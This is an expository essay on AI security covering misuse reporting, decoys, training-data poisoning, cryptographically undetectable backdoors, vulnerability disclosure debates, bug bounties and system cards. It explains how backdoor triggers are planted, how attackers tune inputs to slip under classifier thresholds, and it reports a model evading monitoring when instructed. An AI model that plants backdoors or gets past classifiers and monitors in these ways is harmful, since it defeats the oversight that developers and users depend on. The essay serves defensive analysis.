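These reports can't show how much misuse there is, because they contain only cases the company noticed and chose to publish. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* notes that none of the 2026 cases involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. Those models may have better safeguards or fewer users, or their misuse may be harder to detect. Amit and colleagues describe undetected attacks as a general problem in computer security, because defenders who don't know how many attacks took place can't calculate what share they caught. Defenders can count false alarms, so they tend to focus on reducing those, which may let more attacks through.

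An operator loses all of this information when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. Apple, for example, couldn't watch the attack on NeuralHash, and a developer who releases an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies. Chen and colleagues say their method can't work in such cases, or against a transfer attack that someone has prepared entirely on a surrogate.

### Decoys

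Defenders can also set traps. A honeypot is a computer that no legitimate user has reason to visit, so an attacker who doesn't recognise it gives himself away by connecting to it. A canary is a smaller trap, such as a false password in a file, that sets off an alarm when somebody tries it.

Decoys are useful mainly because they cause few false alarms. Amit and colleagues note that security data often contains 10,000 harmless examples for each malicious one. At that ratio, a detector that catches every attack but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless activity raises ten false alarms for every real one. A visit to a honeypot is much stronger evidence of an attack than an alert from such a detector.

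The defender has to hide which machines are decoys, but not that decoys exist. Suppose 10 of the 100 machines in a network are decoys, and an attacker knows this but can't tell which ones. If he tries five machines at random, he has a 42 percent chance of hitting at least one decoy. The defender can move the decoys easily, and should do so after any visible reaction to a visit. The decoys also have to look real, because an attacker who can recognise a trap will avoid it, much as informed attackers got around MELON's hidden second run.

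### Goals, timing and unused weaknesses

An attack usually reveals its timing and sometimes its goal. A weakness known only to the attacker can stay secret longer, and the defender can't prepare a specific fix until the attacker uses it. Using it is risky because the attack may leave traces that let the defender work out what happened. The weakness may then be worthless against this target and any others who hear about it.

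Attackers therefore have a reason to save their best methods for important targets. Amit and colleagues observe that sophisticated groups tend to use a piece of malware against only one victim, so no shared database contains it when it arrives. Training a detector on such databases biases it toward missing these groups' malware. Even an attacker who never uses a method may lose the secret, because someone else may find the same weakness and report it.

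### Triggers planted in training data

An attacker can prepare a backdoor's secret trigger long before he needs it. Language models learn from huge amounts of text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes they tested. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is normal. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each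 containing ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and random gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appears, and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The researchers also fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

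Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure during training. They didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. The number 250 is also not universal. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed.

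*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether poisoned text would get into the training data at all, following planted text from web pages through the crawling and filtering that produce a training set. Earlier work had concentrated on sources such as Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067 percent of the documents in a modern collection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) summarises findings that planted text can get through realistic pipelines and that the trigger need not appear explicitly in the training data. A developer who searches the data for suspicious phrases could therefore miss the poisoning. According to the same paper, previous studies measured only what chatbots write, so it examines whether poisoning could also make an AI agent carry out a harmful action.

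Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker moves first, so the defender can inspect the data and the finished model afterwards. This advantage is hard to use without knowing the trigger. In their experiments, the models behaved normally when it was absent and mostly ignored similar phrases. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 33 trillion possibilities, and testing a million every second would take about a year. Defenders who have the parameters can use gradients to search faster, but they may still not find the trigger.

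### A backdoor that inspection cannot find

A company that trains a model for someone else can hide a backdoor in it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays such a company for a classifier of loan applications. The company could secretly sell applicants a tiny change, for instance to the last digits of the requested amount, that guarantees approval. Testing the classifier on ordinary applications wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because they almost never contain the change that triggers it.

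One of their two methods uses digital signatures, in which a secret key signs messages and a public key checks the signatures. The company builds a signature check into the classifier so that the classifier approves any application containing a valid signature. A bank that can only query the model has no practical way to find such an application. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is the basic assumption of modern cryptography. Someone who reads the model's parameters might notice the check but still couldn't forge a signature to pass it.

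The other method hides the backdoor even from a bank that has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called random Fourier features, which computes

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) ).

The vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ are random, and training changes only the weights wᵢ. The dishonest company picks a secret vector k and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ · k is close to a whole number plus ½. Adding k to an application x then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and a refusal becomes an approval.

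To discover this, the bank would have to distinguish the company's vectors from truly random ones without knowing k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient way of doing so would also solve certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new forms of encryption on these problems and believe they are hard even for quantum computers, though nobody has proved that they are. If the cryptographers are right, the bank can't find the backdoor however carefully it inspects the model. The company could even prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, since it tampered only with the random numbers.

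Undetectable backdoors are the clearest case in which full access to a model doesn't remove the defender's disadvantage, but the proof covers only small networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the proof also requires the honest weights to come from a known random distribution. Modern networks have many layers, and training changes all of them. A later proof covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it uses a cryptographic technique that is still impractical. To narrow this gap, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern architectures, including transformers, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a form of undetectability that would hold even if the inspector had unlimited computing power.

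The bank can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the company used them, although this works only if the bank is buying computing power rather than expertise. Or it could run the classifier on several copies of each application, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. Too much noise makes the classifier inaccurate. The bank should keep the amount of noise secret until it has received the model, because a company that knows the amount in advance can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

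*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that an outsider who can only poison the training data can't hide a trigger this well. In the paper's experiments on four language models, the model and the defender both learned an easy secret rule, and neither learned a cryptographically hard one. But the defender often won't have the inputs he needs until the attacker has used the backdoor, and then only if somebody recorded them.

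### Which secrets last

| Secret | Can its owner replace it cheaply? | Does using it reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight's salt | Yes, every day | No |
| Similarity rule of a detector | Only within the limits that false alarms allow | Yes, through rejections |
| Location of a decoy | Usually | Yes, if the attacker notices the reaction |
| Weakness known only to the attacker | No, he has to find another | Often, if the defender keeps records |
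| Trigger planted by poisoning | Not once training is over | Yes, to anyone who records the input |
| Vector k in the random-feature backdoor | Not once the model is delivered | Yes, the difference between x and x + k is k itself |
| Signing key in the signature backdoor | Not once the model is delivered | No |

These secrets are all small, so their owners can guard them easily. One backdoor uses a vector k that is invisible in the parameters, but anyone who compares one altered application with its original can copy it. The other uses signatures, which can be used repeatedly without revealing the key, but the check may be visible in the model. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a single backdoor could have both advantages.

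The salt does best in the table, but it didn't stop the attacks of Feng and colleagues, which worked without learning it. A defender choosing what to hide should therefore also ask whether an attacker could succeed without learning the secret. A query history is neither small nor replaceable, but it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance in the same way, because an attacker who knows that the operator keeps one still adds to it with every query.

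## Whether publishing a weakness helps attackers or defenders

Outside researchers who mean no harm are the first to find many weaknesses in machine learning systems. They can tell the company that runs the system, a wider group of defenders, the public or nobody. Publishing a weakness informs both attackers and defenders, so its effect on security depends on which side can do more with the information. Computer security specialists debated this long before chatbots existed, but not all of their reasoning applies to machine learning models.

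### Anderson's theorem

*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, presents his 2002 theorem that, under standard assumptions about software reliability, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally. Opening a system here means making its flaws easier to find, for instance by letting anyone read the source code.

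Suppose that flaw i causes a failure Eᵢ times per hour of random testing. The probability that testers still haven't found it after t hours is e^(−Eᵢt). If they fix every flaw as soon as they find it, the expected failure rate after t hours is

Σᵢ Eᵢ · e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t,

where K depends on the quality of the original code. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. After 1,000 hours, they have probably fixed nearly all the flaws that show up once in 100 hours, but few of those that show up once in 10,000. The result is exact if there are as many flaws that take 10 to 100 hours to find as flaws that take 100 to 1,000, and so on at every scale. Anderson argues that large programs come close to this pattern after long testing.

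Now suppose that closing the system makes every flaw λ times harder to find. Attackers find each flaw at the lower rate Eᵢ/λ, but so do testers, whose t hours of work achieve only as much as t/λ hours would have achieved on an open system. The failure rate is therefore

Σᵢ (Eᵢ/λ) · e^(−Eᵢt/λ) ≈ (1/λ) · K/(t/λ) = K/t,

and λ cancels.

For example, let λ be 5 and K be 1, and suppose that testers have worked for 10,000 hours. An attacker then needs the following time, on average, to find a flaw:

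| | Attacker has the source code | Attacker doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the source code | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Testers didn't have it | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

The attacker needs 10,000 hours whether everybody has the code or nobody does. A company would prefer that its own testers can read the code and attackers can't. Anderson argues that outsiders usually do most of the testing. A large product may have dozens of paid testers who can read the code and tens of thousands of trial users who can't, and the users' combined effort soon outweighs that of the paid testers even if λ is 100. He cites an estimate of 3 to 5 for λ in mature software.

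This reply is less convincing for AI companies that can automate their testing. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 may well be more effective than everything outsiders have tried. A company that does most of its own testing, with full access to its model, is closer to the top right corner and benefits somewhat from keeping the parameters secret.

### Late fixes, related flaws and rare flaws

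The theorem assumes that there are enough flaws for statistical methods to apply, that the flaws are independent, that people discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one immediately. Anderson doesn't think these assumptions hold in the real world. He offers the theorem as a way to identify what makes openness better or worse in a particular case.

Fixes are often late. According to one study, IBM fixed flaws in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Many customers also put off installing updates, sometimes sensibly, because an update can break a system they depend on. Attackers can use a published flaw until customers install the fix.

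Flaws can also be related, so that finding one leads to others. Banks used special processors to protect the PINs of cash cards, and for about 20 years few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Secrecy had protected the processors, but it had also kept anyone from noticing how weak they were.

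A system with a huge number of rare flaws favours the attacker. Anderson imagines a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker would find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours would find about 1,000 flaws, or 0.1 percent, and the attacker's flaw is probably not among them.

Eric Rescorla, another security researcher, concluded that if flaws are numerous and independent, publishing and fixing one hardly makes updated software safer but makes software without the fix trivial to attack. Other researchers argued for faster disclosure or greater legal liability, because vendors may do little without pressure. Anderson's experience gives their view some support. He once gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before he published it, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.

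### When nobody can fix the flaw

Of Anderson's assumptions, immediate fixing is probably the least realistic for machine learning. He doesn't discuss flaws that nobody can fix, but it is easy to add them to his model. Let U be the rate at which an attacker with open access finds such flaws. Testing never reduces U, so the failure rate is

- U + K/t for an open system
- U/λ + K/t for a closed one.

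With the same numbers as before and U equal to one failure per 1,000 hours, an attacker needs about 910 hours if the system is open and 3,330 if closed. More testing reduces only K/t, so the ratio between the two times approaches λ. This is an inference from the model that Anderson did not prove, but it suggests that openness helps attackers more than defenders when flaws can't be fixed.

If a flaw can't be fixed, keeping it secret only delays attackers. Once an attacker finds it, he can keep using it and tell others about it. A defender who knows about the flaw can still limit the harm, for example by no longer letting the model approve payments.

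### Swire's four cases

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire asked how the military saying "loose lips sink ships" and the computer security saying "there is no security through obscurity" could both be right. His answer, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, considers separately how disclosure helps attackers and how it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
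|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open source |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military | Information sharing |

A map of a minefield is an example of the military case, because disclosing it would help the enemy and the army would learn little from outsiders' comments. The fact that chatbots can be jailbroken is in the public domain, and repeating it makes little difference to anyone. In the information-sharing case, disclosure helps both sides a lot, so defenders have a reason to share the information with one another without making it public.

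Swire thinks computer security differs from military security mainly because attackers can easily try again. A hidden tripwire may catch the first intruder, but those behind him see what happened and step over it. Attackers can make many attempts against firewalls, popular software and encryption methods, and can learn from each attempt.

Swire uses L for how much an attacker learns from one attack. *Swire on Disclosure*, a review of his draft by Shostack + Friends, objects that L is harder to estimate than he suggests, and that a defender who underestimates it will rely too much on secrecy. Swire agreed in a comment that L is often hard to estimate. MELON illustrates the problem, since an attacker who knew nothing about its hidden test could usually get past it by learning from repeated queries.

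According to the same review, people who favour openness tend to assume that attackers already know everything relevant and so learn nothing new from publication. The reviewer thinks attackers need only enough information to get started, since they can work out the rest by trial and error. Swire replied that if attackers need so little, there is less reason to keep a weakness secret. But the reviewer also points out that outsiders can't easily tell how well information circulates among criminals.

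Swire also finds that publication helps defenders most when many independent users must protect themselves and nobody can reach them privately or order them to install a fix. If a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, however, a researcher can tell the developer privately, and the developer can change the model for everyone. Open-weight models are much closer to Swire's description. Their developers usually don't know who has a copy, so only a public warning will reach most users, and attackers will read it too.

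### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines what determines the two effects. It starts with "counterfactual possession", meaning that someone would have obtained the knowledge without the publication. Attackers may discover a weakness themselves or hear about it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does no harm because another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument and suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

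Attackers also need enough skill to use what they read. The people who gain most from a publication are therefore those who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range of skill a "Goldilocks zone".

Suppose 1,000 people would like to carry out a certain attack. Twenty of them could invent it themselves, 150 could do it after reading a paper, and 600 could do it if the paper came with working code. The paper enables 130 more people to carry out the attack, and the code another 450. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the scientific idea matters most to highly skilled attackers who nearly had it already, the code to less skilled ones, and a trained model to those who can't afford to train their own.

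AI agents enlarge this middle group by helping unskilled people use published attacks, but they may also shrink it by helping others discover attacks without reading about them. The first effect seems stronger so far, at least in the *Claudini* experiment, where the agent relied heavily on published attacks.

How much publishing a weakness helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about it, how many more people will now work on it, whether a good fix exists, and how hard the fix is to distribute. These factors favor defenders of ordinary software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

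Publishing a weakness in locks works out badly for defenders. In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the customs of his own field, computer security.

Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often resembles the case of the locks. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate the head of a company on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and very hard to change. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research that could be misused will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. It leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the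 harm.

This conclusion applies less well to flaws in the models themselves. When a researcher finds a jailbreak, the main defender is usually a large company with its own experts and central control of the system. Nobody has that kind of control over how people answer the telephone. Even so, the company may not know how to remove the flaw.

### The staged release of GPT-2

Shevlane and Dafoe's main example is GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It therefore released four versions one at a time, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes.

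| 2019 | Parameters of the released version |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

During these nine months, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four research institutions early access to the larger versions. In May, it published sample text from all four versions so that others could train programs to recognise such text.

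OpenAI called its release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a phrase from computer security. Critics of the release also borrowed arguments from that field. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of the model, partly to show that withholding it was pointless. One of them pointed out that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month. A student in Munich also replicated the model but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers.

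Shevlane and Dafoe object that both sides borrowed too much from computer security. A one-month delay makes sense if a vendor can write a patch in that time. But with GPT-2, the weakness was in the potential victims, who tend to assume that fluent text has a human author, and OpenAI couldn't patch that.

OpenAI found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 in public forums, but they seemed to have little technical skill, and there was no clear evidence that any of them had tried it. Solaiman and colleagues warn that governments and sophisticated criminals are much harder to observe, and they knew of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. We can't tell from these findings whether delaying GPT-2's full release was worthwhile. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

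The students' replication is easier to interpret. It suggests that secrecy delayed access for capable groups by months at most, and OpenAI concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once it had described the model and released a smaller version. Less capable people probably did have to wait. A staged release also works only if the developer can keep control of the parameters. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its developer began offering it as an online service.

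### Three weaknesses in models

If a researcher finds a jailbreak that the developer can remove by retraining, publishing it before the retraining helps attackers a lot, and the developer needs only a private report. The situation is close to Anderson's ideal case only after the retraining. The researcher should therefore tell the developer, wait for the fix and then publish, so that other developers can check their own models.

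A private warning worked well for the attack that recovered the last layer of OpenAI's models, which Google and OpenAI dealt with about three months after being warned. However, they only had to change an interface. Companies can be less sure that retraining has removed a jailbreak, because a variation may still work. The replacement for Grok 4.3, for instance, resisted the old jailbreaks for biological weapons but was no safer in other areas. Such flaws are related, so publishing a jailbreak that a company has fixed may help attackers find one that it hasn't. The old version of an open-weight model also stays in circulation.

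Next, suppose someone finds a new way to make adversarial examples for an image classifier, and no known defence stops it. Most defenders and attackers already know that such classifiers are easy to fool, so they learn little from one more altered picture. But a method that needs fewer queries or less skill helps the middle group of attackers immediately, and the classifier's owner can't repair the model in response. By the reasoning above, keeping the method secret would help the owner for a while.

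The classifier's potential customers are defenders too. A bank that might use it to check identity documents can't improve the model, but it can choose another product or have employees check the results. The bank can make that decision without the attack code if it knows how often the attack works and under what conditions.

Many companies may have the same flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier team's finding that one invisible character could disrupt the language systems of several companies. The team reported the flaw to the companies but received little response, and most did not fix it at the time.

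Private disclosure is difficult when a flaw affects many companies, even if all of them want to help. If ten companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of fixing the flaw by the deadline, the chance that all ten do is about 35 percent. Waiting for the slowest company leaves the others' customers without a public explanation, and each additional company that knows about the flaw could leak it. The researcher may also overlook some affected companies, whose customers would learn of the danger only from a publication. Setting a fixed publication date and telling all the companies in advance seems the best compromise, but it is a poor one if the flaw is very dangerous and some companies have no way to fix it.

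### The danger of false confidence

In all three examples, someone already knows about the weakness and is deciding whether to tell others. But if researchers generally kept quiet, fewer people would look for weaknesses, and defenders might believe that their systems were safe. Nasr and colleagues, who broke 12 published defences for language models, make this argument in their ethics statement. They admit that someone could misuse their automated attack but say that not publishing would be more dangerous, because people would keep building and installing defences that only appear to work.

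The argument is strong for these defences. A company that trusted the designers' own tests might have let an AI agent read strangers' emails and send money. After reading the new results, the company could restrict what the agent is allowed to do, which would protect the company even if nobody repaired the defence.

But it doesn't follow that researchers should always publish everything. An attack's success rate and a general description of how it works can be enough to show a company that its defence fails. Nasr and colleagues argue that defenders also need the methods, so that they can test new defences properly. The experience of Kurakin's team at Google DeepMind supports this argument, because the only published attack program the team could reproduce was too weak to be a useful test. Google DeepMind had the resources to build a better one, but a small company probably wouldn't have them.

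Researchers could give such tools only to people who design or test defences. This would help defenders without immediately giving working code to less skilled attackers, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and the tools might leak. The case for full publication is stronger when an attack is easy to reinvent from its description, because withholding the code then mainly slows down honest testers.

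### Reporting flaws to AI companies

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is computer security's standard compromise between silence and immediate publication. The researcher tells the vendor first, gives it enough time to fix the flaw, and then tells the public. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose a similar process for machine learning, covering flaws that are not security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. They note that the people who run the existing system have little experience judging such cases. For instance, the method for getting malware past Cylance's detector received an official warning note but no entry in the standard list of software vulnerabilities.

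Many AI companies are not ready to receive reports of flaws. Piao and colleagues examined the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025 and found that 36 percent had no public channel for reporting flaws. About 40 percent ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws, and their policies treated different kinds of AI flaws very differently.

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
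|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that they know how to fix or that threaten their own property. Google excluded jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that model safety problems were unsuitable for a bug bounty because it couldn't fix them directly. These are reasonable grounds for not paying for every jailbreak, but they give researchers the least incentive to report privately when publication is most likely to help attackers.

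Companies have since created separate programmes for some of these flaws. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of AI-specific safety problems, including prompt injections that take control of a user's agent at least half the time. This public programme still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in a private programme. Since July, the private programme has offered $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats OpenAI's biological safety test on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 was also eligible through July 27.

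Anthropic also pays for universal jailbreaks. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks of a system it had not yet released. Looking for flaws before release is especially useful because the company can fix them before any attacker has access. The continuing programme, described in *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, covers deployed models and aims to provide one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

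These bounties give skilled people a reason to tell the company about a jailbreak instead of selling it or posting it online. But participants in OpenAI's biological programme have to sign a non-disclosure agreement. If the agreement covers the jailbreak itself, other developers whose models have the same weakness may never hear of it. According to an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, outsiders can't tell which safety reports OpenAI has accepted or why. This makes it hard for researchers to judge whether a report is worth the effort, and for the public to judge whether the programme works.

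Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. A researcher who wants to warn everyone has to fill in a separate form for each organisation, with 7 to 53 fields per form. Only two of the forms included a question about whether the flaw was already public, although the people who handle reports said they needed to know this to decide what was urgent.

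Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system that lets a researcher write one flaw report and send it to any number of developers and coordinating bodies. They warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports. Researchers tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and their comments led to improvements, but there is no evidence yet on whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

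### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may not report a weakness if they expect the company to sue them or close their accounts. Testing for jailbreaks usually means asking a model for things its terms of service forbid. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrate flaws. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. According to Piao and colleagues, 67 percent of disclosure policies that mention AI flaws include a safe harbour, compared with only 18 percent of those that don't.

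American law partly protects researchers. In 2022, the Department of Justice said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, a lawyer from the bug bounty company HackerOne says this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who studies whether a chatbot gives biased answers, for example, may not be doing security research in the usual sense.

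Copyright law was another worry, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on protected works. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt research on the trustworthiness of AI, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Office's view that common methods of testing AI don't break this law, reported in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA* (Alger, 2024), limited the harm. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the head of the Office attributed the researchers' difficulties to the companies' control of their platforms. The Office began its next review of exemptions in June 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, 2026), but by the same reasoning, a new exemption wouldn't stop a company from closing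 a researcher's account.

Voluntary promises by companies can reduce the legal risk to researchers. HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support researchers if someone else makes a claim against them.

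The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls. Many AI products run on another company's model, so a researcher who tests such a product with its maker's permission could still lose access to that model. The researcher may also find that the weakness is in the model and that its developer has made no such promise.

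## What developers should publish about their models and defences

Developers also have to decide what to publish about a model before anyone reports a flaw in it. Much of this information goes into a system card, a document about the model's abilities, risks and safeguards that developers usually release with the model. Customers, researchers and regulators read these cards, and attackers can too. Whether openness improves security depends on what the developer reveals, because different facts are useful to different readers.

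### Who gains from what

The least a developer can reveal about a defence is that it exists. In the games with image classifiers, revealing this worsened the defender's results by about one percentage point at most. Hiding how a defence affects people can harm honest users. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a safeguard that Anthropic announced in June 2026, which would have silently interfered with Claude's answers to some questions about building AI systems. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Users would have known that the safeguard existed but not when it was active, so a chip designer who got a bad answer couldn't have told whether the model or the safeguard was responsible. Anthropic dropped the plan after researchers protested.

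When Anthropic's classifiers detect a risky cybersecurity request, a less capable model answers instead. The switch is fairer to users if they can see it, but then attackers can also see that a classifier flagged their request.

Attackers gain more from learning how a defence works, though they may be able to guess most of a general outline. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that small, fast classifiers choose which content to examine. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then judges that content, sometimes without making the user wait. An attacker can infer that getting past the small classifiers may be enough, but he still doesn't know what they look for. Other companies learn a way to make careful checking affordable.

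Customers have the most to gain from a measured failure rate. Attackers can estimate it by trying, while a company that wants an email assistant would have to hire specialists to do the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections, compared with 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability

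- 1 − 0.9623¹⁰⁰, or 98 percent, against the older model
- 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰, or 19 percent, against Astra.

Real attempts are not independent, so developers should also measure what attackers achieve with a given number of attempts. OpenAI does this for jailbreaks in a test the model passes only if it resists every attempt. Publishing failure rates can lead attackers to the weakest product, but it also gives that product's developer a reason to improve it.

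"Threshold" can mean two things. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards. Publishing it lets outsiders check whether the developer keeps its promises and gives attackers almost no help. A classifier's threshold is the score above which it blocks a message. Knowing this score doesn't help an attacker on its own, but if it is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who also has a copy of the classifier can rewrite a request on their own computer until it scores 0.79. Customers rarely need this number if they know how many attacks the classifier misses and how many harmless requests it blocks.

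Information about training data helps researchers look for gaps and lets authors find out whether a developer used their work. It can also help an attacker collect similar data for a surrogate model or choose where to plant poisoned text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that website owners can easily recognise the company's crawler and tell it not to visit their sites. A dishonest owner could instead show the crawler text that human visitors never see.

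Developers can't legally keep everything about their models secret. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* mentions an existing state law that requires developers to post documentation about their training data, and the EU requires a public summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also states that Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so attackers know there is no base model to look for.

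### Two system cards from September 2026

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same parameters. Fable has extra safeguards and is available to anyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is available directly only to vetted people and organisations. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Both companies therefore have strong reasons to protect their safeguards, but they still disclose a good deal in their cards.

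| | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Defences | Classifiers that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks | Training to refuse, classifiers, and monitoring whenever the model uses tools |
| Reported result | No evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable | 99.79% of indirect prompt injections resisted |
| Admitted weakness | Mythos gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models | The model can sometimes evade monitoring when told to |
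| Training data | "A proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic data | "Diverse datasets", filtered to reduce personal information |
| Limit on what readers learn | The card links to a redacted risk report | Jailbreak results leave out the classifiers that protect the real product |

The last row makes the two companies' results hard to compare. OpenAI explains that it runs its main safety tests without the surrounding safeguards to make sure that the model itself behaves well enough. This is a sensible way to develop a model, but customers use the complete product, and these figures don't measure how often it fails. Anthropic's statement concerns the complete product. It reports no critical jailbreak, but how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was. It also leaves open how many less serious jailbreaks there are.

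Neither company gives security as its reason for describing the training data so briefly. The word "proprietary" suggests a commercial reason, and a developer can have a good business reason to withhold information that would not help attackers.

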